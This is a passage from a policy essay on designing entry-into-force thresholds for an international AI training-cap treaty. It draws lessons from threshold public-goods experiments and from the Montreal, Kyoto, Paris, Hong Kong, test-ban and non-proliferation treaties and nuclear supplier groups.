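So some people will sacrifice their own gain to deny others a free ride, which makes the threat to cancel more believable than it is in the stability model. But carrying out the threat usually left everyone worse off without bringing the holdout in. After members rejected a near-complete coalition, a player who had stayed out joined in the next round 45 per cent of the time in groups of four, but only 28 per cent in the larger groups.

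For an AI agreement, this favours a short list of necessary members and a treaty that becomes binding automatically, without a second vote on whether the turnout is acceptable. The resentment may be weaker than in the laboratory if the outsiders have few chips, because a training cap would barely constrain them and they avoid no real burden by staying out. A capable state that refused to join would be more likely to be resented.

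### A known danger point and an unknown one

In the games above, players knew exactly how much each contribution was worth, but the negotiators of an AI treaty do not know how much coverage would prevent a disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how this kind of uncertainty affects cooperation.

Four hundred students in Magdeburg, Germany, played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and put them into a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid each member of the group €0.05. If the pool fell short of a danger point, each member lost €15. Before buying, each player proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

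Ten groups knew that the danger point was 150 chips, and eight of them reached it. Another ten knew the danger point but not the size of the loss, which could be from €10 to €20, and all ten reached it. In the remaining twenty groups, the danger point was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and half of these groups did not know the size of the loss either. All twenty suffered the loss. Groups that were unsure only of the danger point on average proposed 166 chips, pledged about 158 and contributed 77.

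The payoffs explain why. Suppose everyone plans to contribute 15 chips and the danger point is known to be 150. A player who holds back five chips saves €4.75, net of the small return on them, but loses €15 in the resulting disaster. If the danger point could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the group can be sure of safety only if everyone contributes 20. A player who then holds back one chip saves €0.95 and raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which costs €0.15 on average. Holding back therefore pays, and each player knows it pays for the others too.

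This gives a limit to how much uncertainty cooperation can survive. If R is the width of the range in which the danger point might lie, X the loss, c the price of an expensive chip and b its return to the buyer, the last chip is worth buying only if

R ≤ X/(c − b)

With these payoffs, the limit is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with ranges on either side of the limit, again with ten groups of ten students for each range.

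| Danger point, in chips | Groups certain to avoid the loss, out of ten | Players who contributed at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 | 18% |

With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that were not certain to be safe had at least a 30 per cent chance of being safe. With a range ten chips wider, every group failed. The results in the first and last rows match those of the 2012 experiment so closely that they probably come from the same sessions and therefore should not count as a replication.

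The formula also shows that players can tolerate more uncertainty when they stand to lose more. If they stood to lose €95 instead of €15, it would be in their interest to cooperate even with a threshold range of 100 to 200, though neither experiment tested this. Likewise, a government that expected a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI could accept considerable doubt about the coverage required, while one that thought the danger small would have reason to free ride even if the doubt were slight.

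### Replications and a danger point that moves

Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, replicated the basic result in a longer game. They put 240 people at an Australian university into groups of six. Each player had $40 and could contribute up to $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, every player lost 90 per cent of their remaining money.

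When players knew that the danger point was $120, nine of ten groups reached that sum. When it could be anywhere from zero to $240, three of ten did. Some groups learned halfway through that the range had narrowed. Narrowing it to $84–156 made little difference, with four of ten groups reaching $120. When the range narrowed to $108–132, seven of ten groups reached $120, though with so few groups the improvement over three could be due to chance.

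Groups may fail to avoid a danger even when they know the threshold, if meeting it takes a large contribution. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell recruited 750 people online, put them in groups of five and gave each person 40 tokens. Each version of the game had 25 groups. When groups knew they had to contribute 100 tokens, half of their total, to avoid the danger, all of them did. When they knew the threshold was 150, 64 per cent reached it. When it could be anywhere from 100 to 200, 28 per cent reached 150.

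Uncertainty did less harm when the average danger point was lower. With a range of 50 to 150 tokens, 80 per cent of groups still reached 100, and contributions were not reliably lower than when the danger point was known. So uncertainty does not always prevent cooperation, at least when players can watch one another over several rounds.

Players in all these uncertain games at least knew the odds. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* covers a harder case, in which players knew neither the danger point nor how likely each value was. It reports that groups did worst in this case, while every group succeeded when it knew the danger point. Groups did better when there were early signs that players would contribute and share the burden fairly. An AI treaty would face the harder case, since no past record gives the odds that a given level of coverage will suffice.

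### From equal students to unequal states

The most obvious difference between these games and an AI treaty is that the players have equal power and states do not. Among ten equal players, each contribution barely changes the group's chance of success. Suppose instead that containing AI requires covering between 80 and 100 per cent of the world's computing power, with every value equally likely, and that all other states have joined. A state with 10 per cent of the world's computing power would raise the chance of success from 50 to 100 per cent by joining, while a state with 1 per cent would raise it only from 95 to 100 per cent. Uncertainty should therefore weaken the incentive to join much less for the United States or China than for a small country that hosts data centres.

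Experiments with unequal players give some support to the idea that large players will lead if they can communicate. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a game by Tavoni and colleagues in which three rich and three poor players faced a known danger point. For the first three rounds, the software made the poor players contribute the maximum and the rich players nothing. When players could then choose for themselves, the groups mostly kept to that pattern. When players could announce pledges, rich players signalled that they would make up the difference, poor players trusted them, and far more groups avoided the loss. Hurlstone and colleagues cite another experiment in which an unknown danger point also reduced cooperation among players with unequal funds.

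Alliances could make cooperation easier than it was in the laboratory, where players were anonymous and decided separately. If the United States could bring in most of its allies, a treaty among forty states might depend on only a few independent decisions, which would make it more like Detemple and Kosfeld's groups of four than their groups of twelve.

However, the success rates in these games are probably too optimistic for an agreement with weak inspection. Players could break a pledge but could not fake a contribution, because the software recorded every payment. A state could sign a training cap and hide some of its chips, and suspicion of such cheating could discourage even governments that would otherwise cooperate. The games also left out the chance of winning a race.

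A treaty's entry-into-force threshold could partly compensate for an unknown danger point by giving states a definite number to aim for. McEvoy's players almost always joined when they knew all six were needed. States might do the same if their refusal would void the treaty, even if nobody knew how much coverage was needed to prevent a disaster. However, none of these experiments combined a participation rule with an unknown danger point.

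Better algorithms could also raise the coverage required after the treaty takes effect. Some groups in the 2025 online experiment faced a similar problem. They learned after five rounds that the danger point, which they had expected to be around 100 tokens, was between 145 and 155. Their contributions rose sharply, but only 36 per cent of these groups reached 150. A group that had contributed 50 tokens in the first five rounds needed the maximum from every player in every remaining round to reach that total. Negotiators who wait for clear evidence before seeking wider coverage could have just as little room to catch up.

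## Treaties that took effect at a set share of the problem

Most treaties take effect once a fixed number of states have ratified them, regardless of which states those are. A few also require the ratifying states to account for a minimum share of the activity that the treaty controls. Negotiators have used such rules for ozone-depleting chemicals, greenhouse gases and the scrapping of ships.

| Treaty | States required | Share required | Adopted | In force |
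|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 11 | Two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 | 55% of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 | December 1997 | February 2005 |
| Paris Agreement | 55 | 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | December 2015 | November 2016 |
| Hong Kong Convention | 15 | 40% of world shipping, and yards able to recycle 3% of members' fleets in a year | May 2009 | June 2025 |

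Each of the last three treaties reached the required number of ratifications before the required share. The gap was two weeks for Paris, two and a half years for Kyoto and at least 21 months for the Hong Kong Convention.

### The Montreal Protocol

CFCs are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. They thin the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol, industrialised members had to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by 1999.

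The Montreal Protocol was to take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven ratifications had come in by then from parties "representing at least two-thirds of 1986 estimated global consumption" (UNEP, *Article 16*). Otherwise it would take effect ninety days after the condition was met. The treaty text published by the British government defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports (FCDO 1990). A state therefore counted toward the threshold according to how much it used, including imports, and a state that made CFCs only for export added nothing.

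A state could block the treaty alone only if it accounted for more than a third of world consumption, and none did. By the deadline, 29 states and the European Community had ratified. Together they accounted for roughly four-fifths of world consumption, so late ratifiers had little bargaining power.

The threshold did not, though, account for states whose use of CFCs was about to grow. China and India consumed little in 1986, so the treaty could take effect without them. But both were getting richer and would soon want many more refrigerators. If they had stayed outside the treaty, their growing use could in time have offset much of the cuts its members made.

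To bring in such states, the treaty required members to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and members later agreed to stop selling to them too. Barrett argues that this deterred states from staying out, and that the threat was believable because members had their own reasons to restrict trade. If they cut production and outsiders didn't, factories and sales would move to the outsiders, which economists call leakage. The parties also threatened to ban goods made using CFCs, but never needed to. When Russia later threatened to break its obligations, they hinted at trade restrictions, and Barrett reports that this worked too. He thinks the trade measures clearly discriminated between countries in a way world trade rules forbid, but no state had complained.

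Penalties alone would have been hard to justify against poor countries that had done little of the damage. The original treaty gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply, but China and India still stayed out. In London in 1990, the members created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra costs poorer ones face in giving up the chemicals. They budgeted $160 million for the first three years and promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009, every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

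It also helped that CFCs turned out to be cheap to replace. The US was the largest consumer, and its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the country would gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone, so it had little reason to free ride. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and it expected to sell the replacements.

The order of events suggests that the threshold mattered less than the trade measures or the money. States met it before the fund existed and while China and India were still outside the treaty. Its main effect was probably to make early ratification safer. The effects of the trade measures and the money are harder to separate, because both were in place by the time China and India joined. But neither country had joined when the treaty included only trade penalties and a delay, which suggests that the money was decisive for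 them.

The treaty also used a share rule for tightening limits on chemicals it already controlled. Tighter limits needed a two-thirds vote, from members that together accounted for at least half of all members' consumption, and they bound even those who had voted against them. In 1990 the members replaced the goal of halving CFC use with one of ending it by 2000. Without such a rule, tightening limits that prove too weak requires another round of ratification.

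Not everyone complied with the treaty, even though every country had joined. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and a later study traced much of the increase to eastern China. They could detect the rise because the gas spreads through air that anyone can sample, whereas hidden AI chips leave no such trace.

### Kyoto and the Russian veto

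The Kyoto Protocol limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. Article 25 required ratification by "not less than 55 Parties" before the treaty could take effect. These had to include industrialised countries that together produced "at least 55 per cent of the total carbon dioxide emissions for 1990" from all industrialised countries. Developing countries, which accepted no limits, counted towards the number of parties but not the share of emissions.

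An official table fixed each industrialised country's share of emissions. The United States had 36.1 per cent, Russia 17.4, Japan 8.5 and Germany 7.4. If a treaty needs T per cent and states with r per cent have refused, any remaining state with more than 100 − T − r per cent is pivotal, meaning that its refusal would block the treaty. No state was pivotal for Kyoto at the start, because even the United States had less than the 45 per cent needed to block it.

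Before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate declared that it opposed any treaty that set no limits for developing countries. McLean and Stone write in *The Kyoto Protocol* that European negotiators took this for a bargaining tactic. President Clinton never submitted the treaty to the Senate, and in March 2001 the Bush administration rejected it.

| Refusing states | Highest share the rest could reach | Pivotal states among the rest |
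|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | None |
| United States | 63.9% | Russia |
| United States and Australia | 61.8% | Russia, Japan, Germany |
| United States and Russia | 46.5% | Treaty cannot take effect |

After the United States refused to ratify, the Kyoto Protocol could take effect only if the other holdouts' combined share of emissions was no more than 8.9 percentage points. It could do without Japan, whose share was just below that, but not without Russia, whose share was almost twice as large. When Australia also refused in June 2002, the treaty would have needed both Japan and Germany too, but they had just ratified and could no longer hold out. By 2004 more than 120 countries had ratified, but the treaty was still 11 points short. *Russia agonizes over Kyoto Protocol* described Russia as having "effective veto power", since worldwide support did not count towards the emissions threshold.

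The treaty's terms already favoured Russia. Its target allowed it to emit as much as in 1990, although its emissions had fallen by more than a quarter when Soviet industry collapsed, and it could sell the difference to countries that were over their limits. Russia did not ratify even after talks in Marrakesh in 2001 gave it almost twice as much credit for its forests, which McLean and Stone calculate raised its effective target to 105 per cent of 1990 emissions.

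Russia next wanted to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), which the European Union could block. The EU had insisted that Russia raise its low domestic energy prices to world levels. AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004) reported that the EU dropped this demand in May 2004 and backed Russian membership, and that Russia promised to move ahead on Kyoto. According to DW, President Putin told reporters that the EU had "met us halfway" and that this would help Kyoto.

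That autumn the Russian parliament approved the treaty in under a month. The lower house vote was 334 to 73, according to RFE/RL's *Trading Hot Air For WTO Support* (2004). Russia noted in its ratification statement, which appears in WIPO's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, that the protocol "can enter into force only if the Russian Federation ratifies it". Russia did not join the WTO until 2012, because it also needed the agreement of other members.

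Some observers doubt that the WTO was the main motive. openDemocracy's *Climate policy according to Gazprom* argues that the state gas company's hopes of selling emission credits mattered far more, and cites estimates that Russia gained about $10 billion a year from the treaty. *A Review of Kyoto Protocol Adoption in Russia* (Firsova and Taplin, 2024) attributes the delay mostly to bargaining with the EU and finds that Russia was slow to set up the system it needed to earn money from credits. The timing of the EU deal favours Firsova and Taplin's account. Either way, the governments that made concessions could not bring the treaty into force without Russia.

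Those concessions weakened the treaty before it took effect. McLean and Stone report that the average target rose from 96.6 per cent of 1990 emissions at Kyoto to 101 per cent after Marrakesh, where other countries won forest credits too. Russia's membership added 17 percentage points to the treaty's coverage, but other members could buy its surplus allowances instead of cutting their own emissions. With a threshold of 40 per cent, the treaty would have taken effect about two years earlier and Russia would have had no veto.

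Even full ratification by industrialised countries would have left out the fastest-growing emitters. The countries that eventually had Kyoto targets in force produced about 43 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide from burning fuel in 1990 and about 28 per cent in 2008, excluding international shipping and aviation. Their emissions fell by 9 per cent over that period, much of it because of the Soviet collapse, while emissions from all other countries rose by 76 per cent.

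Kyoto also had no equivalent of Montreal's trade measures. Barrett faults the negotiators for putting most of their effort into targets and little into how to get states to join. He also explains that trade measures would be much harder to apply to the climate, because making almost anything causes emissions and nobody can work out the amount for each traded product. AI chips are closer to CFCs in this respect, since they are a narrow class of goods made by a few companies.

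### Paris: a threshold with no veto

The Paris Agreement kept the number 55 but applied it to a different measure, requiring 55 parties that together produced "an estimated 55 per cent of the total global greenhouse gas emissions". China had about 20 per cent on the official list and the United States about 18, so the two together could not have blocked the agreement. They joined on the same day in September 2016, and it took effect two months later, less than a year after its adoption.

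The arithmetic only partly explains why Paris took effect so quickly. Joining was also easy, because each government sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Harstad shows that an agreement with modest terms can attract more members than one with demanding terms. Nearly every state joined Paris, but global emissions were higher in 2024 than in 2015. Forecasts of warming have fallen since 2015, partly because solar power and batteries became cheap, but they remain well above the agreement's goal. It is hard to say how much Paris contributed to that drop, and its quick entry into force is not evidence either way.

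### Ships and the yards that break them up

Most old ships are scrapped in South Asian yards, where workers take them apart amid asbestos, oil and heavy metals, often on open beaches. The Hong Kong Convention requires members' ships to carry an inventory of hazardous materials and requires recycling yards to draw up a recycling plan for each ship. It could work only if both the states where owners register their ships and the states with the yards joined.

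*Calculation of Recycling Capacity for Meeting the Entry-into-Force Conditions* (2009), from the UN's shipping agency, the IMO, sets out how such thresholds work. Before the treaty could take effect, members' fleets had to make up "not less than 40 per cent of the gross tonnage" of world shipping, and members' yards had to be able to recycle at least 3 per cent of those fleets in a year. Each state's recycling capacity was the volume it recycled in its busiest year of the previous ten. The recycling requirement was presumably meant to ensure that members' ships had somewhere lawful to go.

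Because the recycling test is a share of members' own fleets, every large shipping registry that joined made it harder to pass. IMO's *Calculation of recycling capacity for meeting the entry-into-force conditions* (2021) counted 17 members with 29.8 per cent of world tonnage. Their yards could handle about 14 million tons a year, or 3.3 per cent of their fleets, so they passed the recycling test and failed the fleet test. If registries without yards had brought the fleets up to 40 per cent, the same yards would have covered only 2.4 per cent, too little to pass. Five states did 98 per cent of the world's ship recycling, and only India and Turkey among them had joined, so the treaty could not in practice take effect without at least one of Bangladesh, China and Pakistan.

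Liberia, one of the largest registries, and Bangladesh joined on the same day in June 2023. IMO's *Hong Kong Convention set to enter into force* (2023) put the new totals at 45.8 per cent of tonnage and 3.31 per cent for recycling. If only Liberia had joined, the recycling figure would have been roughly 2 per cent. Bangladesh could have held up the treaty, and Norway had spent only about $4 million since 2015 to help it prepare its laws and train yard workers.

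The convention took effect two years later, sixteen years after its adoption. Offshore Energy's *Global ship recycling rules go live with Hong Kong Convention* says ratification moved "at a snail's pace" and that the EU had gone ahead with its own rules by 2013. Members now account for 57 per cent of world tonnage and include four of the five main recycling states, according to IMO's *Hong Kong Convention entry into force*. The fifth, China, is not a member.

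The ship-recycling treaty is the nearest precedent for an AI treaty with thresholds for both computing power and chipmaking. In shipping, as in AI, many states have some of the equipment, but only a few control an essential stage of its life. Separate thresholds for ships and recycling yards kept the treaty from taking effect without the yards, but they also gave more states a chance to delay it. The comparison is limited because yards in different countries can replace one another, while the stages of chipmaking cannot.

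Counting tonnage by flag also made the convention's share of the fleet look more secure than it was. A shipowner can register a vessel in Liberia without being based there, and many owners change the flag before a ship's last voyage. Owners could therefore remove a large part of the tonnage that brought the convention into force by re-registering their ships. Data centres are harder to move, but their owners can sell them or rent them out.

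### Whose figures, and from which year

Montreal and Kyoto both calculated countries' shares from a past year's figures. This gave governments a fixed target and stopped them from gaining influence by polluting more. But old figures can misstate a country's current importance. Russia's emissions had fallen by 32 per cent by the time its ratification was decisive, so its real share was nearer 12 or 13 per cent than 17. Correcting for that fall alone would not have removed Russia's veto, because with the United States also out, the other ratifiers would have held at most 49 per cent. The base year did, however, create the surplus that Russia could sell.

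The shipping rule instead used current figures, so the tonnage needed to reach 40 per cent kept rising as the world fleet grew, by 37 per cent between 2011 and 2020. The 17 members' fleets in 2021 would have met the threshold if measured against the world fleet of 2011. Computing power has grown far faster than shipping, so an AI treaty with a frozen base year would soon misstate countries' shares, and one with current figures would need frequent counts.

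Someone also has to supply the numbers used to measure the share. Montreal's Article 16 refers to "estimated" consumption without listing the estimates or naming who should make them. This caused little trouble because the ratifiers' share was well above the threshold. Kyoto used the figures governments had reported for their own emissions by the day it was adopted. Ukraine had a target under the treaty but had not reported in time, so it was missing from the emissions table and its ratification added nothing to the 55 per cent. The official list for Paris combined emissions from different years, using 2013 for the United States, 2005 for China and 2000 for India.

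For ships, the IMO's secretary-general was the certifier and took recycling volumes from a commercial publisher's annual statistics. This was probably the most reliable arrangement of the four, since neither the certifier nor the publisher was a state that stood to gain from the result. It worked because ships are large and listed in public registers. Governments would have more to hide about their AI chips, and if the count were close, the result could depend on an estimate that one of them disputes.

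None of these treaties requires its coverage to be tested again after it takes effect. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number needed for it to take effect, unless its text provides otherwise. Finke surveyed a group of arms and environmental treaties, including Montreal and Paris, and found none that set conditions for the whole treaty to lapse. Canada left Kyoto in 2012 and the United States left Paris for the second time in January 2026, and both treaties continued to bind the remaining parties. An AI treaty would also stay in force after losing a state with a large share of the world's chips, unless its drafters included a recurring coverage test.

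## Treaties that named essential states, and export-control groups with no threshold

A share rule does not name the states that must join, although Kyoto ended up depending on Russia. Negotiators can instead name the essential states in the treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, is an extreme case because it cannot enter into force until all 44 states it lists have ratified it. The UN General Assembly adopted it in September 1996, and thirty years later it is still not in force.

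### How eight essential states became 44

The negotiators mainly wanted to stop eight states from testing. Five were the recognised nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other three, India, Israel and Pakistan, had nuclear programmes and had not promised to forgo weapons.

Most delegations would have accepted a simple number of ratifications. Johnson (2009), a campaigner who reported on the talks from Geneva, writes in the history *Unfinished Business* that Britain, Russia and China insisted that all eight states ratify. Egypt supported them because it wanted Israel bound, and Pakistan because it wanted India bound. The United States would have settled for the five nuclear powers plus some number of others.

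In June 1996, a British minister told Parliament that the nuclear test-ban treaty would be "fully effective" against the spread of nuclear weapons only if it included every nuclear-capable state that no other agreement prevented from testing (Hansard, 1996). In effect, Britain wanted the treaty to have no legal force until all of those states had joined.

In March 1996, Britain suggested a formula that covered only the eight. Japan and South Africa feared that it would give India, Israel and Pakistan a status close to that of the recognised nuclear powers, and Israel did not want the attention. The negotiators therefore looked for a neutral rule that would still cover all eight. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks, proposed a list of the 37 states that would host certain monitoring stations or laboratories. India did not want to be on any list, so it withdrew its stations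 from the network.

The final rule names the states that took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that hosted the talks, and that had nuclear reactors according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). FAS's *Annex 1 to the Treaty* explains that this rule covered the eight without looking arbitrary. The rule also covered 36 others, including Bangladesh and Peru, and gave each a veto.

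India had said in advance that it would not sign. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said that if any countries insisted on listing India, "those countries did not want the Treaty to enter into force". The British ambassador thought a strict list would reassure Pakistan, and that India would then join because it would hate to be the only one outside the treaty. Pakistan voted for the treaty but declined to sign until its regional situation allowed, which diplomats took to mean until India signed.

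Johnson doubts that every state that demanded all eight really required it. She cites a former American official who recalled a Russian memo proposing that the five nuclear powers sign among themselves if the Geneva talks failed. This is weak evidence, but if the memo existed, Ramaker gave way to a demand that Russia might have dropped. The British government also told its ambassador to be more flexible in late June, after President Clinton spoke to the prime minister, but by then the talks were almost over.

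### Nine missing ratifications

By July 2026, 179 states had ratified the treaty, most recently Tonga, according to CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). The list in UNODA's *History of the Treaty* shows that 35 of the 44 required states have done so. The other nine are China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed it.

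The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, says Russia did this to "mirror" the American position. Russia remains a signatory, so it still must not act against the treaty's purpose.

Only six of the nine states that have not ratified are among the eight that the list was meant to include. The other three, Egypt, Iran and North Korea, are on it because the drafters wanted a neutral rule. Even if the six all ratified, North Korea alone could keep the treaty from entering into force.

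A treaty that requires ratification by a long list of states may fail to take effect even if every government supports it. If each state has a 5 per cent chance of failing to ratify, as in the earlier ten-state example, a treaty that needs all 44 has about a 10 per cent chance of taking effect. Iran proposed requiring 65 of the 68 states with nuclear technology, which would raise the chance to about 56 per cent under the same assumption.

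The actual refusals were not independent accidents, however, and several of the rival proposals would have failed too.

| Proposed rule | Proposed by | Would the ratifications of 2026 satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Any 30 states | Japan | Yes |
| Any 60 states | Australia and Indonesia | Yes |
| 40 states, including the five nuclear powers | Sweden | No, three of the five are missing |
| 65 of 68 states with nuclear technology | Iran | No, at least nine are missing |
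| States hosting key monitoring sites or, after five years, any 75 states | Ramaker | Yes, through the fallback, unless ratifiers voted against it |
| All 44 listed states | Final text | No, nine are missing |

India's refusal therefore explains less of the treaty's failure to enter into force than it seems to. Even a list of only the five nuclear powers would have blocked it, because the United States and China never ratified. This comparison assumes that states would have made the same choices under a different rule. Some may have ratified readily because they expected the treaty not to bind them for years. Others might have joined under a lower threshold for fear of being left out. Johnson gives the Chemical Weapons Convention as an example of this fear. It needed ratification by any 65 states, and the Clinton administration won over the Senate in April 1997 partly by arguing that the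 treaty would otherwise start without the United States, which would lose posts and influence in its organisation. Requiring the hesitating state to ratify removes that pressure, because the treaty cannot start without that state.

### A ban that works without being law

The verification system has mostly been able to operate without the treaty in force, although the British government told Parliament in 1996 that it could not. The signatories set up an organisation in Vienna to prepare for the treaty, and it has built a worldwide network that monitors the ground, oceans and air for explosions and samples the air for radioactive traces. When North Korea tested a small device in 2006, the network was only 60 per cent complete, but 20 of its stations detected the explosion.

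Testing has also become rare. The United Nations estimates that states carried out about 2,000 nuclear tests between July 1945 and May 1998, or almost 40 a year. Since the treaty opened for signature, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested, with fewer than 20 explosions between them. The most recent was North Korea's in 2017.

It is uncertain how much of this restraint comes from the treaty. Russia, Britain and the United States had stopped testing by the end of 1992, and France and China carried out their last tests in 1996 before signing. They had learned a great deal from their tests. Soon after the signing, Arnett wrote in *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* that India's refusal could keep the treaty from taking full legal effect, but that every state accepted the norm against testing. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and then stopped, though neither has signed,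 so something other than legal obligation restrains them.

The main thing missing is on-site inspection, which no one can request until the treaty is in force. The United States alleges that China set off a nuclear explosion equal to about ten tons of TNT in June 2020, less than a thousandth of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. China denies it. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), director Daryl Kimball calls the seismic data inconclusive. An inspection might have settled the matter, though it would have needed the votes of at least 30 members of the treaty's executive council.

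The dispute has become part of an argument for testing again. In October 2025, President Trump ordered the US military to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Later statements by other officials did not clarify whether he meant explosions or only missile tests (Lewis and Stein, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, 2025). A year later, the US mission to the United Nations called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). In November 2026, Russia's envoy in Vienna said that Moscow would respond if the United States or others resumed testing (RT, *Ульянов*, 2026). The US government has not given up on monitoring, since it has joined France and Britain in proposing talks on better ways to detect very small tests.

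By mid-November 2026, none of the five nuclear powers had openly resumed explosive tests. If one did, the fact that the treaty is not in force would matter more than it has so far, because the others could respond with their own tests without having to withdraw first. Funding problems also threaten the monitoring effort, according to the Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

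An AI agreement could copy part of this arrangement by counting chips and training inspectors before it became binding. It could not rely on the same restraint, because the nuclear powers gave up an activity that most of them had already stopped, whereas frontier developers would have to give up the work they are investing in most.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty without France and China

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 also named essential states, but only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which were its depositaries (the states that kept its official documents). The treaty could take effect only once these three and any forty other states had ratified it, which happened in March 1970. France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, stayed out until 1992.

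The three named states had led the drafting and wanted the treaty, so their vetoes were harmless. In 1963, the same three had used an even simpler rule for a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The treaty needed only their ratifications and took effect about two months after they signed it. France and China never joined, but France moved its tests underground after Australia and New Zealand took it to the International Court of Justice in 1973.

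The absence of France and China weakened the NPT's limits on the spread of nuclear weapons. Members promised not to help other states acquire nuclear weapons and to export nuclear material and equipment only under international inspection. China had made no such promise, and American officials concluded in the early 1980s that it was helping Pakistan's weapons programme. France said in 1968 that it would behave as if it had joined, but in the 1970s it agreed to sell Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium, and dropped the deal only after American pressure.

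France and China's absence from the NPT did not lead to larger arsenals in either country, because the treaty would have recognised both as nuclear powers and set no limit on their weapons. The treaty still bound the states it was chiefly meant to restrain. West Germany joined in 1975 and Japan in 1976, though both had the industry to build a bomb. By the end of 2008, the treaty had 189 members. Johnson argues that it would probably never have taken effect if it had required every state that was nuclear-capable in 1968 to ratify it first.

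The low threshold did not bring in everyone. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The NPT could survive these failures because its purpose was to keep the number of nuclear states small, and the other members' promises were still worth keeping after a ninth state acquired nuclear weapons.

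The NPT was in force for 22 years before France and China joined. A cap on AI training has less room for failure, because one capable outsider could defeat it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI team estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

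A cap also makes it easier for outsiders to overtake coalition members. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building weapons under the NPT, so no outsider could match them. Under a training cap, the leaders stop increasing the size of their training runs, so, as Finke notes, an outsider with enough chips for a training run at the cap would be roughly level with them.

The comparison fits better if the members want to stop advanced AI from spreading but plan to keep their own. They could begin without some capable states, as the NPT did, provided those states did not sell the technology to others. But such an agreement would let its leading members keep building the systems that a cap is meant to prevent.

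### Supplier groups

The NPT's export rule did not specify which equipment it covered. In 1971, a group of supplier states began meeting in Vienna under a Swiss official, Claude Zangger, to draw up a list. They published it in 1974 and agreed to sell the listed goods only if the buyer accepted inspections of how it used them. The group, known as the Zangger Committee, needed no ratifications and had no threshold. Each government applied the list through its own export licences.

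That same year, India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States then brought together the other main exporters (Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany), and the seven countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975. They published stricter guidelines in 1978. This voluntary group was able to include France, an important supplier that had not joined the NPT.

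A handful of suppliers could influence far more states than had joined them because buyers needed reactors or fuel plants and few countries could sell them. If only one supplier had demanded inspections, the buyer could have gone to a competitor, and the strict supplier would have lost the sale without securing inspections. Once all the main suppliers set the same condition, the buyer could accept it, go without or try to build its own. The group had no entry-into-force threshold, but it needed high coverage of exports, which it had from its first meeting.

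The guidelines are not legally binding, and a member that breaks them faces only complaints from the others, so joining is easy and enforcement is weak. The group grew to 48 governments by 2013, including China, which joined in 2004. It decides by consensus, so members have vetoes too, but over rule changes and new admissions, not over whether existing controls apply. China has used its veto since 2016 to keep India out.

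Supply control fails when buyers find substitutes. In 1944, the United States and Britain set up a joint agency to buy up the world's uranium. They obtained most of the high-grade ore then for sale, and the head of the American bomb project thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb. It took four years, partly because Soviet geologists found ore at home and in Eastern Europe. India likewise built its own plutonium reactor after 1974.

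The suppliers' list also left out ordinary industrial goods, covering only equipment made for nuclear use, and the group did not meet between 1978 and 1991. During those years, Iraq bought machine tools and electronics from Western firms for a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1992, the group added a list of goods with both civilian and nuclear uses. It also began requiring buyers to open all their nuclear sites to inspection, not only those that used imported equipment.

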